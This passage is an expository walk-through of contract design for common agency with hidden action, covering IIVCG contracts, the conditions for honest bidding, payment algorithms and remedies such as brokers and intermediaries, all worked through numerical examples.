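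Hidden action makes the designer's task harder than running an auction. An auctioneer can hand the item to the winner, but the designer cannot order the agent to take an action that nobody else can see. The payments therefore have to make the principals bid honestly and make the agent want to take the best action.

In Example C, the agent can work, at a cost of 1, or shirk, at no cost. Work succeeds with probability 0.75 and shirking with probability 0.25. Principal 1 bids 2 for failure and 6 for success, and principal 2 bids 2 for failure and 3 for success. We assume for now that both bids are honest.

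| | Work | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to principal 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Expected value to principal 2 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Agent's cost | 1 | 0 |
| Welfare | 6.75 | 5.25 |

The agent should therefore work. An action's declared welfare is its welfare calculated from the bids, and it equals true welfare when the bids are honest.

### The IIVCG family

Alon and colleagues define a family of contracts that they call incomplete information VCG, or IIVCG. A contract belongs to the family if it meets two conditions:

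- Whatever the bids are, the agent's most profitable action is the one with the highest declared welfare.
- Each principal's expected payment is h minus the others' welfare.

Here, the others' welfare means the value the other principals declare for the chosen action, minus the agent's cost. The amount h, which we can call the base charge, can differ from one principal to another. It may depend in any way on the other principals' bids, but not on the principal's own bid.

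In Example C, the combined welfare of principal 2 and the agent, from principal 1's point of view, is 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 if the agent works and 2.25 if it shirks. Principal 1 therefore pays 0.5 more on average when the agent works, which equals their combined loss.

#### Why honesty is the best bid

A principal keeps its true expected value from the agent's action minus its expected payment. Substituting the second condition gives:

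own true value + the others' welfare − h

The first two terms add up to the total welfare of the chosen action, calculated from this principal's true values and the others' bids. The principal cannot change h, so its bid affects its payoff only through the action the agent chooses, and it wants the action with the highest total. An honest bid makes declared welfare equal to that total, which the agent then maximises, so no other bid can lead to a better action for this principal. This holds whatever the others bid, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

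If principal 1 bids honestly in Example C, the agent works and principal 1 keeps 6.75 − h. If principal 1 instead bids 2 for both outcomes to save money, the principals' total bid for success is only 1 higher than their total bid for failure. Work raises the chance of success by 0.5, so its declared benefit is 0.5, which is less than its cost of 1, and the agent shirks. Principal 1 pays 0.5 less but loses 2 in value, so it keeps only 5.25 − h.

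Exaggerating wouldn't help either. If principal 1 bid 60 for success, the agent would work as before and the expected payment would stay the same, so principal 1 would be no better or worse off than with the honest bid.

The contract can still have bad equilibria, because a dishonest bid can do as well as an honest one. Suppose principal 1 bids 2 for both outcomes, while principal 2 bids 102 for failure and 2 for success. The agent shirks. To get it to work, principal 1 would have to pay an extra 51 on average for something worth 2 to it. Principal 2 cannot gain by changing its bid either, because it would have to pay an extra 1 for work worth 0.5 to it. But neither bid ever does better than an honest one, and principal 2's would be expensive if principal 1 bid honestly. Since other equilibria exist, the case for expecting a good outcome depends on principals recognising that honesty is safe.

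### Why no other contract will do

Alon and colleagues also prove that a contract must be an IIVCG contract if the agent always maximises declared welfare and honesty is a dominant strategy for every principal. Example C shows why.

The agent should work whenever the two principals' declared gains from success add up to at least 2, because half of that total then covers the cost of 1. Principal 2's bid is fixed at a declared gain of 1, so the agent should work if principal 1 declares a gain of at least 1.

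Any two bids by principal 1 that both lead to work must have the same expected payment. Otherwise, a principal whose honest bid was the more expensive one would submit the cheaper one instead. The same is true of any two bids that lead to shirking. Principal 1 therefore faces only two expected payments, one for each action.

The difference between these prices has to be 0.5, as the IIVCG formula gives, to keep principals from understating or overstating their gains. If the difference were 0.8, a principal with a true gain of 1.2, to whom work is worth 0.6, would understate the gain to avoid paying for work. If it were 0.3, a principal with a true gain of 0.8, to whom work is worth 0.4, would overstate the gain. The designer can choose only the base charge, which is the general level of the two prices.

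The same reasoning works with more actions and outcomes. As a principal's bid changes gradually from one possible bid to another, the agent changes its action only where two actions have equal declared welfare. A principal whose true values are close to such a point hardly cares which of the two actions the agent takes, apart from the payment. If the base charge jumped there, the principal would misreport slightly to get the lower charge. The base charge must therefore stay the same throughout the change.

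This argument requires every bid along the way to be a possible set of true values. This holds when the set of possible values is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. In their formal proof, Alon and colleagues use a lemma from Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), which established a similar uniqueness result for VCG mechanisms. Holmström also gave an example in which uniqueness fails because the possible values are not suitably connected.

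A designer has more choice of payments when the principals can have only a few types. Suppose everyone knows that principal 1's gain from success is either 0 or 4. Work is then worth either 0 or 2 to it, and any extra charge for work from 0 to 2 gives it no reason to misreport its gain. A designer who needed more money for the agent could charge principal 1 an extra 2 for work instead of 0.5.

### What each principal pays at each outcome

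The definition fixes only the average payment, but the agent's choice depends on how payments vary with the outcome. Alon and colleagues show that every IIVCG payment can be written as:

payment = (h − the others' welfare) + (w − expected w)

Each principal has its own w, which assigns a nonnegative amount to each outcome. Expected w is the average of w under the action with the highest declared welfare. Only w changes with the outcome, so we can call it the incentive part of the payment.

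The first bracket is the average payment, set so that the principal bids honestly. The second gives the agent its incentive by making payments higher after some outcomes and lower after others. It averages to zero when the agent takes the intended action, so it leaves the expected payment unchanged. If the agent takes another action, the second bracket may not average to zero, and the agent bears the difference.

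The one requirement on the incentive parts is that the agent would choose the action with the highest declared welfare if their sum were its entire pay. When setting each principal's incentive part, the designer may use all the bids, including that principal's own. A principal's bid can therefore affect how much its payment varies, but it can affect the average payment only by changing the agent's action.

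One way to meet the requirement is to set each principal's incentive part equal to its bid. The agent's pay then rises and falls with the total declared value, so the agent chooses the action with the highest total declared value minus cost. Because this always works, *Technical Note—Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (the 2024 *Operations Research* version) can state that every common agency setting has a truthful contract that maximises welfare.

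### The version closest to an auction

The designer still has to choose a base charge. A VCG auction suggests the highest welfare that would be possible if this principal valued every outcome at zero. Combining this with incentive parts equal to the bids gives what Alon and colleagues call the auction-inspired contract. Its formula simplifies to:

payment = the principal's bid for the outcome − its contribution

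A principal's contribution is the amount by which its bid raises the highest possible declared welfare. The contract therefore works like a first-price contract with a refund that does not depend on the outcome. It also resembles the truthful offers in a menu auction, except that the rule uses the bids to calculate how much each principal keeps, instead of leaving the principals to settle it.

In Example C, declared welfare is 6.75 with both principals. Without principal 1, it would be at most 2.25, since work would yield 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 and shirking 2.25. Without principal 2, it would be at most 4, since work would yield 5 − 1 = 4 and shirking 3.

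| | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare without this principal | 2.25 | 4 | |
| Contribution | 4.5 | 2.75 | |
| Payment after failure | 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 | 2 − 2.75 = −0.75 | −3.25 |
| Payment after success | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 3 − 2.75 = 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Expected payment if the agent works | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each principal's expected payment measures its effect on everyone else. Without principal 1, the agent would shirk, and principal 2 and the agent would together be 0.5 better off, so principal 1 pays 0.5 on average. Without principal 2, the agent would still work, so principal 2 pays nothing on average, even though it benefits from the agent's work.

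As in a second-price auction, the price is the smallest value that would have been enough to win. Principal 1 changes the agent's choice if work is worth at least 0.5 to it, and it then pays 0.5. A principal that wanted the project to fail would face the same kind of price. If principal 2 bid more than 2 extra for failure, the agent would shirk, and principal 2 would pay 1 on average, the combined loss to principal 1 and the agent.

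After paying the agent, principal 1 expects to keep 4.5 and principal 2 expects to keep 2.75, which equal their contributions. The payments give the agent an incentive to work, because it receives 5 more for success than for failure. If it works, it receives 0.5 on average and bears a cost of 1, so it loses 0.5, compared with a loss of 2 if it shirks.

But an agent that could decline the job would do so, because even its best action leaves it with a loss. The welfare of 6.75 would then not be achieved. The contract also violates limited liability, since the agent must pay the principals 3.25 when the project fails.

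The shortfall can be larger. Suppose both principals had the same values as principal 1. The agent would work for either of them alone, so neither principal's bid would change its choice. Both would pay nothing on average, and the agent would bear the full cost of 1. In general, the agent is most likely to go unpaid when the principals agree, because no single bid then decides what it does.

VCG auctions have a related weakness, in that their budgets may not balance. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* lists efficiency, honest bidding and willing participation among the properties of the mechanism, but not a balanced budget. In common agency, the payments go to the agent, so the agent bears any shortfall.

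Changing the incentive parts does not solve the problem. In Example C, work becomes worthwhile if the agent's total payment is 2 higher after success than after failure. Principal 1 could provide the whole difference with an incentive part of 0 after failure and 2 after success. Principal 1 would then receive 1 from the agent after failure and pay it 1 after success, while principal 2 would pay nothing. The agent would owe much less after a failure, but it would still receive 0.5 on average for work that costs 1. Only a higher base charge can raise the average, and a principal will accept one only if it still expects to gain.

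## Checking that principals will take part and the agent never pays

A contract satisfies individual rationality if a principal that bids honestly never expects to pay more than it gains, whatever the others bid. It satisfies limited liability if no principal ever collects money from the agent. Limited liability also ensures that the agent will take part, because it can always choose the free action and lose nothing.

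The auction-inspired contract always satisfies individual rationality, but it violates limited liability in Example C. Alon and colleagues prove that in some settings no IIVCG contract satisfies both. They also give a procedure for identifying these settings and computing payments that satisfy both conditions in all the others.

### A conflict with only one principal

Suppose an agent can do a job carefully, at a cost of ε, or carelessly, at no cost. Careful work always gives a good result, and careless work gives a good result half the time. There is one principal, who may value each result at any amount from zero upwards, and nobody else knows these values. Suppose also that under some IIVCG contract the principal will take part and the agent never pays.

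Let the principal value a good result at 3ε and a bad one at 0. Welfare is 3ε − ε = 2ε with care and 1.5ε without, so the contract has to induce care. Write g for the payment after a good result and b for the payment after a bad one. The agent takes care only if:

g − ε ≥ g/2 + b/2

So g must exceed b by at least 2ε. Since b cannot be negative, g is at least 2ε, and a principal whose agent takes care always pays g.

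In an IIVCG contract, the expected payment is the base charge h minus the others' welfare. With no other principals, the others' welfare is −ε, where ε is the agent's cost. The expected payment is then h + ε, which reaches 2ε only if h is at least ε.

Now let the principal value both results at 0. Careless work is then efficient and costs nothing, so the principal expects to pay h. But h may depend only on other principals' bids, and there are none, so it is the same number as before. The principal therefore expects to pay at least ε for work that is worth nothing to it, which violates individual rationality. (This is the proof in the paper's appendix. The sketch in the main text leaves out the second pair of values, and without it there is no contradiction.)

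With one principal, every IIVCG contract charges the principal the agent's cost plus a constant. If the principal could see the work, the constant could be zero. Because the work is hidden, the agent makes a profit of at least ε from careful work, and the price of careless work must then rise by the same amount to keep bids honest. If the contract instead charged 2ε for careful work and nothing for careless work, a principal with values of 3ε and 0 would keep ε by bidding honestly, but 1.5ε by pretending not to care about the result.

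The constant has to cover the largest profit that hidden action gives the agent, but not exceed the welfare available when the principal's values are lowest. In the earlier example with easy, middling and hard actions, the hard action gives the agent a profit of about 1.71 and the principal values every outcome at 3 or more, so any constant between those figures works. With a constant of 3, the principal pays 100.4 on average for the hard action and keeps 2.6, compared with 1 under a first-price contract.

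Alon and colleagues compare their result to a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which rules out trading mechanisms that are both efficient and budget-balanced. That theorem requires two parties with private values, while Alon and colleagues' result requires only one.

### The exact test

With several principals, whether a suitable contract exists depends on how the most they will pay compares with the least the agent must receive.

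An honest principal keeps the highest declared welfare minus its base charge. The base charge cannot depend on the principal's own bid, so it has to be acceptable even if the principal's true values are the ones that leave it with the least. The largest acceptable base charge is therefore the lowest that the highest declared welfare could be across this principal's possible values, with the others' bids held fixed. Subtracting the others' welfare from that charge gives the largest expected payment the principal will accept, called its ceiling.

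Suppose that in Example C everyone knows that each principal's value for every outcome is between 2 and 6. Welfare is lowest when a principal values both outcomes at 2.

| | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare if this principal's values were 2 and 2 | 4.25 | 6 |
| Others' welfare when the agent works | 1.75 | 4 |
| Ceiling | 2.5 | 2 |

Work is worthwhile for the agent if success pays 2 more than failure. Under limited liability, the cheapest way to create that gap is to pay 2 after success and nothing after failure, which costs 1.5 on average. The principals can afford this because their ceilings add up to 4.5.

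Alon and colleagues prove that an IIVCG contract satisfying both conditions exists exactly when, for every possible combination of bids:

least total payment that induces the efficient action ≤ sum of the principals' ceilings

Such a contract clearly cannot exist in a setting that fails the test. When a setting passes, we can construct one by setting every base charge to its maximum, so that each principal expects to pay exactly its ceiling. We then divide the cheapest incentive payments among the principals so that no one's average share exceeds its ceiling. Each principal pays its share plus a flat amount that brings its average payment up to the ceiling. Neither part is negative, and the flat amounts do not affect the agent's choice.

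If a setting fails the test, applying limited liability only to the total payment would not help, because the smallest payment in the test is already a total.

### Computing the payments

Alon and colleagues turn each step into a linear program, a problem of finding the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Computers can solve such problems quickly. Their Algorithm 1 calculates what each principal pays from the bids and the outcome.

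1. For each principal, it finds the maximum base charge. The program chooses possible values for this principal, along with a number h that must be at least the welfare of every action under those values and the others' bids. It makes h as small as possible. The algorithm then subtracts the others' welfare to get the ceiling.
2. It finds the cheapest nonnegative payments that make the efficient action at least as profitable for the agent as any other.
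3. It compares the average cost of these payments with the sum of the ceilings. If the cost is higher, it returns "Impossible" and stops.
4. It divides the incentive payments into shares that keep within the ceilings.
5. It charges each principal its share of the incentive payment for the actual outcome, plus the flat amount that brings its average up to the ceiling.

The program in step 2 is the one that finds the cheapest contract for a single principal. Dütting and colleagues trace it to 1983 work by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. With only two actions, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome whose probability rises by the largest factor when the agent takes the intended action. In Example C, work makes success three times as likely and failure a third as likely, so only success earns a payment.

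Some actions cannot be induced by any payment. According to Dütting and colleagues, this happens when a mixture of other actions gives the same odds of each outcome at a lower average cost. An efficient action can always be induced, because such a mixture would have higher welfare than the efficient action, and so would at least one of the actions in it, which is impossible. Step 2 therefore always has a solution.

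In Example C, any division of the incentive payments stays within the principals' ceilings. If the principals split them equally, each pays an incentive of 0 after failure and 1 after success, or 0.75 on average. Principal 1 adds a flat payment of 1.75 to reach its ceiling of 2.5, and principal 2 adds 1.25 to reach its ceiling of 2.

| | After failure | After success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
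| Principal 1 pays | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Principal 2 pays | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Agent receives | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |

The agent nets 3.5 from either action and, by the usual convention, works. Principal 1 keeps 2.5 and principal 2 keeps 0.75.

Applying the same steps to the twelve-principal example removes its coordination problem. Action X is free, so the least payment is zero. Each principal's ceiling is also zero, because its values could be zero and the agent should choose X even without that principal. All twelve bid honestly and pay nothing, and the agent chooses X because the alternatives cost it something. Welfare is 10, compared with 1 in the bad first-price equilibrium.

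### One check for each action

Algorithm 1 tests only the bids it receives, but a designer needs to know before anyone bids whether the contract will succeed for every possible combination of bids. There are infinitely many combinations, but the least payment depends on the bids only through the action they make efficient. In Example C, all the combinations that lead to work have the same least payment of 1.5, so the designer needs to check only the one of these with the lowest total ceiling.

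Algorithm 2 does this for each action in turn. A fourth linear program finds the lowest total of the ceilings over all the bids that make the action efficient and all of each principal's possible true values. The program is linear because the condition that the action has the highest declared welfare is a set of linear inequalities in the bids. Algorithm 2 then runs Algorithm 1 on the bids that give this minimum. If Algorithm 1 returns "Impossible" for any action, the setting has no suitable contract. With five actions, the designer runs five checks, however many bids are possible. Both algorithms run in time polynomial in the numbers of principals, actions and outcomes.

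The check for the free action always succeeds, because its least payment is zero and ceilings are never negative. In Example C, that leaves only the check for work. A principal's ceiling for work is its lowest possible value plus any loss that work causes to the other principal and the agent together. The ceilings have their lowest total when each principal's bid would justify work on its own, for example when both bid 2 for failure and 6 for success. Neither ceiling then includes a loss, so both are 2. Even this lowest total, 4, exceeds the least payment for work, 1.5, so a contract exists.

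### How much guaranteed value the principals need

If the values in Example C could be as low as 0, each ceiling would fall by 2, to 0.5 for principal 1 and 0 for principal 2. The total of 0.5 would be less than the 1.5 the agent needs, so no IIVCG contract could satisfy both conditions.

The test has to cover all bids. If the lowest value were 0.5, for example, the ceilings for the bids in Example C would be 1 and 0.5, and their total of 1.5 would be just enough to pay the agent. But if both principals bid 0.5 for failure and 6 for success, each ceiling would be 0.5, and the total of 1 would not be enough. The lowest value has to be at least 0.75 for the contract to work whatever the principals bid.

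More principals make the condition easier to meet, because the agent's minimum payment stays at 1.5 while each principal adds its guaranteed value to the total. With ten principals, each would need a guaranteed value of only 0.15.

These figures assume that a principal gets nothing if it stays out. That may be true of clients who lose access to a broker unless they sign up, but not of a town that gets cleaner water whether or not it pays. In Example C, principal 2 keeps 0.75 under Algorithm 1, but it would have 2.75 if it could stay out and still benefit from the work the agent does for principal 1. Principal 2 would then have good reason not to take part, even though individual rationality would still hold. Before relying on the test, a designer should therefore measure each principal's values relative to what it would get by staying out.

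### Who keeps the gain

Algorithm 1 makes the incentive payments as small as possible but then charges every principal its ceiling. In Example C, the agent receives 4.5 on average, although 1.5 would be enough to get the agent to work.

This does not fit a remark in the 2021 paper, where Alon and colleagues say the algorithm favours the principals because it charges them only the minimum needed to motivate the agent. The remark is about settings where everyone knows the principals' values. Each principal then has only one possible set of values, so its ceiling is everything it expects to gain. If everyone knew the values in Example C, the algorithm would charge the principals 5 and 2.75, and the agent would keep all the welfare, 6.75. The abstract of the 2024 version, *Technical Note—Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency*, lists the contract's desirable properties but does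 not claim that it favours either side.

Lower payments can also meet every requirement, although Alon and colleagues do not give the following calculation. With values again between 2 and 6, suppose each principal pays 0.75 more on average than under the auction-inspired contract. The extra charge does not depend on any bid, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. Average payments under the auction-inspired contract are never negative, so the agent receives at least 1.5 on average when it should work. The incentive is 0 after failure and 1 after success, and each principal can provide half of it and pay any remainder of its average payment as a flat amount. When the agent should shirk, all payments are flat. Under the auction-inspired contract, an honest principal keeps at least 2, the lowest value it can have, so it can afford the extra 0.75.

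With the bids in Example C, principal 1 then pays 0.5 after failure and 1.5 after success, and principal 2 pays 0 and 1. Their expected total payment is 2.

The total can be even lower if each principal pays on average either 0.75 or its auction-inspired payment, whichever is higher, when the agent works. The average payment when the agent shirks then differs from this by the amount that the IIVCG formula requires. In Example C, each principal then pays 0 after failure and 1 after success, and the total is 1.5, the least that will induce work.

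| Contract in Example C | Principal 1 keeps | Principal 2 keeps | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Auction-inspired payment plus 0.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 1 |
| The higher of the two amounts | 4.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

Welfare is 6.75 in every row, so the choice affects only how the parties share it. The advantage of charging the ceilings is that it works whenever any IIVCG contract does. Lowering a principal's base charge for one set of bids by the other principals lowers it for every bid that principal might make alongside them, so the designer must then check that the agent still receives enough in all those cases.

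### Estimating a principal's value from the others' bids

Alon and colleagues also propose the weighted IIVCG contract, which has a simple formula. It replaces each principal's bid with an estimate based on the other principals' bids. A principal cannot change this estimate, so using it to set the principal's payment gives the principal no reason to lie.

The designer begins by subtracting the lowest entry in each bid from all its entries, which leaves only the differences between outcomes. A bid of 2 for failure and 6 for success becomes 0 and 4. The designer then distributes each adjusted bid among the other principals' estimates, using weights that add up to 1. The weights might reflect similar circumstances, such as living in the same city. For each outcome, a principal pays:

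its estimate for that outcome + the shortfall

The shortfall is how far the welfare of the chosen action falls below the highest possible welfare when the estimate replaces the principal's bid. Neither part can be negative, so the contract always satisfies limited liability. The estimates add up to the total of the adjusted bids, so the agent's pay rises with the total declared value and the agent chooses the efficient action.

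Individual rationality holds only if replacing a principal's true values with its estimate never raises the highest possible welfare. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they do not raise this maximum.

Example C fails this condition. With only two principals, each one's adjusted bid becomes the other's estimate, so Principal 2's estimate is 0 for failure and 4 for success, although its true values differ by only 1. Using the estimate would raise the highest welfare from 6.75 to 7. Principal 2 pays 4 after success, or 3 on average, for work worth only 2.75 to it. Algorithm 1 succeeds with the same bids, so a setting that fails the condition may still have a suitable contract.

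The weighted contract does work if the highest possible value is at most twice the lowest and the weights going into each estimate also add up to 1. Then neither an adjusted bid nor an average of adjusted bids can exceed the lowest possible value. For example, values can range from 3 to 6 but not from 2 to 6. Suppose principal 1 bids 3 for failure and 6 for success, and principal 2 bids 3 and 4. Principal 2 now pays 3 after success, or 2.25 on average, for work worth 3.75 to it. Principal 1 pays 1 after success, far less than the work is worth to it.

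Alon and colleagues give a second case with suitable weights, in which all the principals have the same expected value for each action. This case is less useful because, as they note, first-price contracts already lead to the efficient action.

### Accepting less than the best welfare

When the test fails, the designer has to give something up. Alon and colleagues leave open whether a contract could always satisfy both individual rationality and limited liability if it only had to come close to the best welfare.

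A single principal that can choose its own contract, subject to limited liability, never has to accept a loss and has no reason to misstate its values. In the example with careful and careless work, it would choose between paying nothing for careless work and paying 2ε after a good result for careful work. With values of 3ε and 0, it would choose careless work, and welfare would be 1.5ε instead of 2ε. Whatever the principal's values in that example, welfare is at least two-thirds of the best possible. With q actions, the bound from Bhaskar and colleagues guarantees at least 1/q of the best.

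When several principals each choose their own contract, the problems of separate offers return. In *BROCADE*, Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026) describe welfare maximisation with hidden actions and private values as still largely open. They study several principals who hire several agents for a single project that succeeds or fails. A contract may exclude some principals from the benefits of success, and the agents receive exactly what the principals pay. Shi and colleagues prove that, even with two agents, such a contract cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the value that a large enough budget could produce if it uses no randomness and makes honesty a dominant strategy.

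The proof works as follows, with numbers chosen for convenience. One agent can add 0.1 to the chance of success at a cost of 1, and another can add 0.9 at a cost of 90. Payments are due only after success, so the cheaper agent needs a payment of 10 and the more expensive one needs 100. Only one principal values success, at either 10 or 100. If its value is 10, it can afford only the cheaper agent and must pay the full 10. If its value is 100, hiring the more expensive agent would take all of it, so the principal would do better to bid 10, get the cheaper agent, and have a 0.1 chance of keeping 90. An honest contract therefore cannot use the more expensive agent alone, and hiring both would cost 110, which is more than the principal's value. The expected value is at most 10, although a budget of 100 could have produced 90.

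However, Shi and colleagues measure the principals' value without subtracting the agents' costs. The more expensive agent produces an expected value of 90 at a cost of 90, so its welfare is zero. The cheaper agent produces 10 at a cost of 1, so its welfare is 9, and no other choice of agents does better. The contract that scores badly by their measure is therefore efficient when the principal's value is 100, and the theorem does not settle the question that Alon and colleagues left open.

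## Other remedies: intermediaries, brokers and shared information

If no contract based on bids is suitable, the principals can still change who deals with the agent or what evidence they pay for. Each of the main alternatives addresses a different problem.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider pays the principals | Free-riding on a risk-averse agent's effort | An outsider who accepts risk and cannot deal with the agent |
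| An intermediary hires the agent | The same | A risk-neutral party that alone may deal with the agent |
| A broker applies a published rule | Principals' private values | A subsidy, or the power to exclude principals |
| Principals pool their results | The agent's profit from hidden effort | Separate tasks with verifiable results |
| Principals pay in proportion to results | Not knowing the exact odds | The average result of each level of effort |

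### An outsider who pays the principals

Bernheim and Whinston suggest the first two remedies for the loss that arises when principals deal separately with a risk-averse agent. Example A shows how these remedies work. Suppose success gives each of two principals an extra 2.5, so Q is 5. If they acted together, they would pay for high effort, but when they make separate offers, the only equilibrium is low effort.

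A principal that switched the agent from high to low effort would lose 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 in expected value but save 1.54, including the full 0.16 that compensates the agent for risk.

An outsider, such as an insurer, could agree to pay each principal 0.04 after success and collect 0.16 from each after failure. If the agent works hard, the outsider breaks even on average. Success is then worth 2.7 more than failure to each principal, instead of 2.5, so a principal that switches the agent to low effort loses 1.62 and still saves only 1.54. High effort is therefore an equilibrium.

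Bernheim and Whinston's equilibrium test gives payments that work in general. Write y* for the cooperative total payment, and let the outsider pay the principals, between them,

(J − 1)(q − y*)

minus a fixed fee. Adding this to the principals' total value q, and setting y0 equal to y*, turns the test expression into J(q − y), apart from the fee. The cooperative outcome maximises this by definition, so it passes the test.

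The outsider gains when the agent slacks, because it then collects more often than it pays. In the example, low effort would earn it 0.24 on average. If the outsider could deal with the agent, it could also flatten the agent's pay and keep the 0.16 saved on risk. It would then in effect be a third principal, and its interest in failure would exactly offset the extra interest in success that it gave the others. Q would return to 5, while the threshold for high effort would rise from 5.13 to 5.4, leaving the principals further from the cooperative outcome than before.

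### An intermediary who hires the agent

Alternatively, the principals can make their offers to a risk-neutral intermediary, who then writes the agent's contract. The intermediary can obtain low effort by paying the agent 4 and high effort by paying 6.92 on average. To the principals, the intermediary is like a risk-neutral agent with those two costs, and separate offers to such an agent can achieve the cooperative outcome.

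In the example, the principals together pay the intermediary 7.89 after success and 3.03 after failure, and the intermediary pays the agent the usual 7.84 and 3.24. The intermediary breaks even at either effort level, so by the usual convention it chooses high effort. A principal that changed its offer to get low effort would lose 1.5 and save only 1.46, half of the 2.92 difference in cost, because it would no longer keep the whole saving on risk.

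This arrangement fails if a principal can also approach the agent directly. The principal could charge the agent 3.84 after success and pay it 0.76 after failure, leaving the agent with 4 either way and no reason to work hard. The principal would save 1.46 on its payments to the intermediary and collect an average of 0.16 from the agent, for a total of 1.62, which exceeds its loss of 1.5. The intermediary would lose 0.16 because it would still be paying the agent for risk that the agent no longer bore.

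Neither remedy removes the equilibrium with low effort. If the agent's pay is flat, a principal that wants high effort must still cover the whole extra cost of 2.92 alone, for a gain of 1.5, or 1.62 with the outsider's payments. The principals therefore also need a way to coordinate on the better equilibrium. Choosing the outsider's payments also requires knowing the principals' total value, which is a problem if their values are private.

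### A broker with a published rule

In *BROCADE*, Shi and colleagues place a broker between the principals and the several agents working on their project. Unlike the intermediary above, the broker follows a fixed rule instead of pursuing its own profit. The scheme has four steps.

1. The broker announces what each principal will pay it, and what it will pay each agent, for every possible set of bids. It also announces which principals will be allowed to benefit from the project.
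2. The principals bid simultaneously.
3. Each agent decides whether to work, given the payments that follow from the bids.
4. If the project succeeds, everyone pays and receives the announced amounts. If it fails, no money changes hands.

If the broker pays out exactly what it collects, the principals could achieve the same result by paying the agents directly. The broker simplifies the design, since ten principals and ten agents need 20 payments instead of 100. But it makes new results possible only if it pays out more than it collects and someone covers the difference.

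For honest bidding to be a dominant strategy, a principal's chance of benefiting must never fall when it raises its bid. That chance is zero for an excluded principal and equals the project's chance of success for an included one. Shi and colleagues prove that whenever this condition holds, some set of payments makes honest bidding dominant. If a principal's bid determines only whether it is included, an included principal pays the lowest bid that would have kept it in.

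#### What the broker can guarantee

If the broker can run a deficit, it can choose agents as if the principals' total declared value were available to pay them, and it can let every principal benefit. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and the expected value is at least a fixed fraction of the most that such a budget could produce. The proof covers a broad class of projects, including those where each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. However, the constants in the proof multiply to about 6,200, so the guaranteed fraction is tiny. Typical results may be much better, but the theorem does not show this.

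A broker that must break even faces the conflict described in the previous section, where no honest contract without randomness can guarantee any fraction of a similar benchmark. Randomness helps only to a degree, because with n agents, every honest contract of this kind achieves less than 2/n of the benchmark in some case, however few principals there are.

Shi and colleagues therefore use a less demanding benchmark, whose budget is a quarter of the most that two or more principals would pay at a single price. Their randomised contract, SATOSH, divides the principals into two groups by tossing coins and calculates the most each group could raise at a single price. The group that could raise more then shares a bill equal to the amount the other group could raise. Its members cannot reduce the bill by bidding less, because it depends only on the other group's bids. The contract's expected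 value falls short of the new benchmark by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of principals and does not depend on the number of agents.

#### What carries over to one agent

The model is much simpler with one agent who either works or does not. It assumes that the project cannot succeed unless someone works, so success proves that the agent worked. If the work costs 2.5 and succeeds half the time, a payment of 5 after success covers the cost on average, and the agent makes no profit from hidden effort. In Example C, by contrast, the project succeeds a quarter of the time even when the agent shirks.

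A broker that can run a deficit should hire this agent whenever the bids total at least 5, which is exactly when the work adds to welfare. The contract is then fully efficient, but the deficit can be large. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two principals each value success at 1 and the agent always succeeds at a cost of 1. The agent would work for either principal alone, so neither has to pay anything, and the broker must cover the whole cost. The auction-inspired contract has the same shortfall, but the agent bears it instead of the broker.

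A break-even broker that can exclude principals can keep the largest number of them who would each pay an equal share of the 5. With values of 6, 5, 4 and 3, all four take part and pay 1.25 each after success. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy because a lower bid cannot reduce a principal's share and may get it excluded. SATOSH hires the agent in only five of the eight equally likely ways of dividing the four principals, and it always excludes at least one of them. Its expected welfare is 1.9, compared with 6.5 under equal shares.

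Equal sharing can still leave worthwhile work undone. Two principals who value the work at 4 and 1.5 would together gain more than its cost of 5, but half the cost is more than the work is worth to the second, and the full cost is more than it is worth to the first. The rule also requires that principals who don't pay can be excluded, which is possible when a platform controls access to a report but not when a town benefits from a cleaner river.

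### Pooling results when the agent does separate jobs

Principals whose agent does a separate job for each of them can gain by paying for their results jointly. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, success is worth 1 to a principal and has a probability of 1/3 if the agent shirks and 1/2 if it works. Working costs the agent 1/18. To get the agent to work, a principal acting alone has to pay it 1/3 for success, and so keeps 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 on average.

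Two such principals could pay the agent 4/5 if both jobs succeed and nothing otherwise. The agent collects this a quarter of the time if it works on both jobs and a ninth of the time if it shirks on both. The difference in expected pay is 1/9, which exactly covers the cost of working on both. Working on only one job is less profitable than working on both or shirking on both. The principals pay 1/5 on average and keep 4/5.

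| Two jobs | Separate contracts | Joint contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 1 |
| Expected pay | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Agent's cost | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent keeps | 2/9 | 4/45 |
| Principals keep | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The joint contract is cheaper because two successes are better evidence of effort than one. Working instead of shirking makes a single success 1.5 times as likely and a double success 2.25 times as likely. The agent does the same work under either contract, so the principals' gain comes entirely from the agent's profit. The joint contract is also riskier for the agent, since the variance of its pay rises from 0.056 to 0.12. The model leaves out the compensation a risk-averse agent would want for this risk.

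#### How large the gain can be

The gain can be much larger when the agent has more ways to slack. The following version of Bhaskar and colleagues' extreme case uses three actions and a success worth 100.

| Action | Chance of success | Agent's cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.1 | 8 | 2 |
| Hard | 1 | 97 | 3 |

A principal acting alone has to pay 98.89 for success to get the hard action, because the agent would otherwise prefer the middling one. That principal keeps 1.11, so two separate principals keep 2.22 in total. Together they can get the hard action on both jobs by paying 194.02 if both succeed, which leaves them with 5.98 of the total welfare of 6. Slacking on just one job would then reduce the agent's chance of getting the payment by at least 90%.

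The principals keep 2.7 times as much as they would separately, which is close to the earlier limit of n times for n actions.

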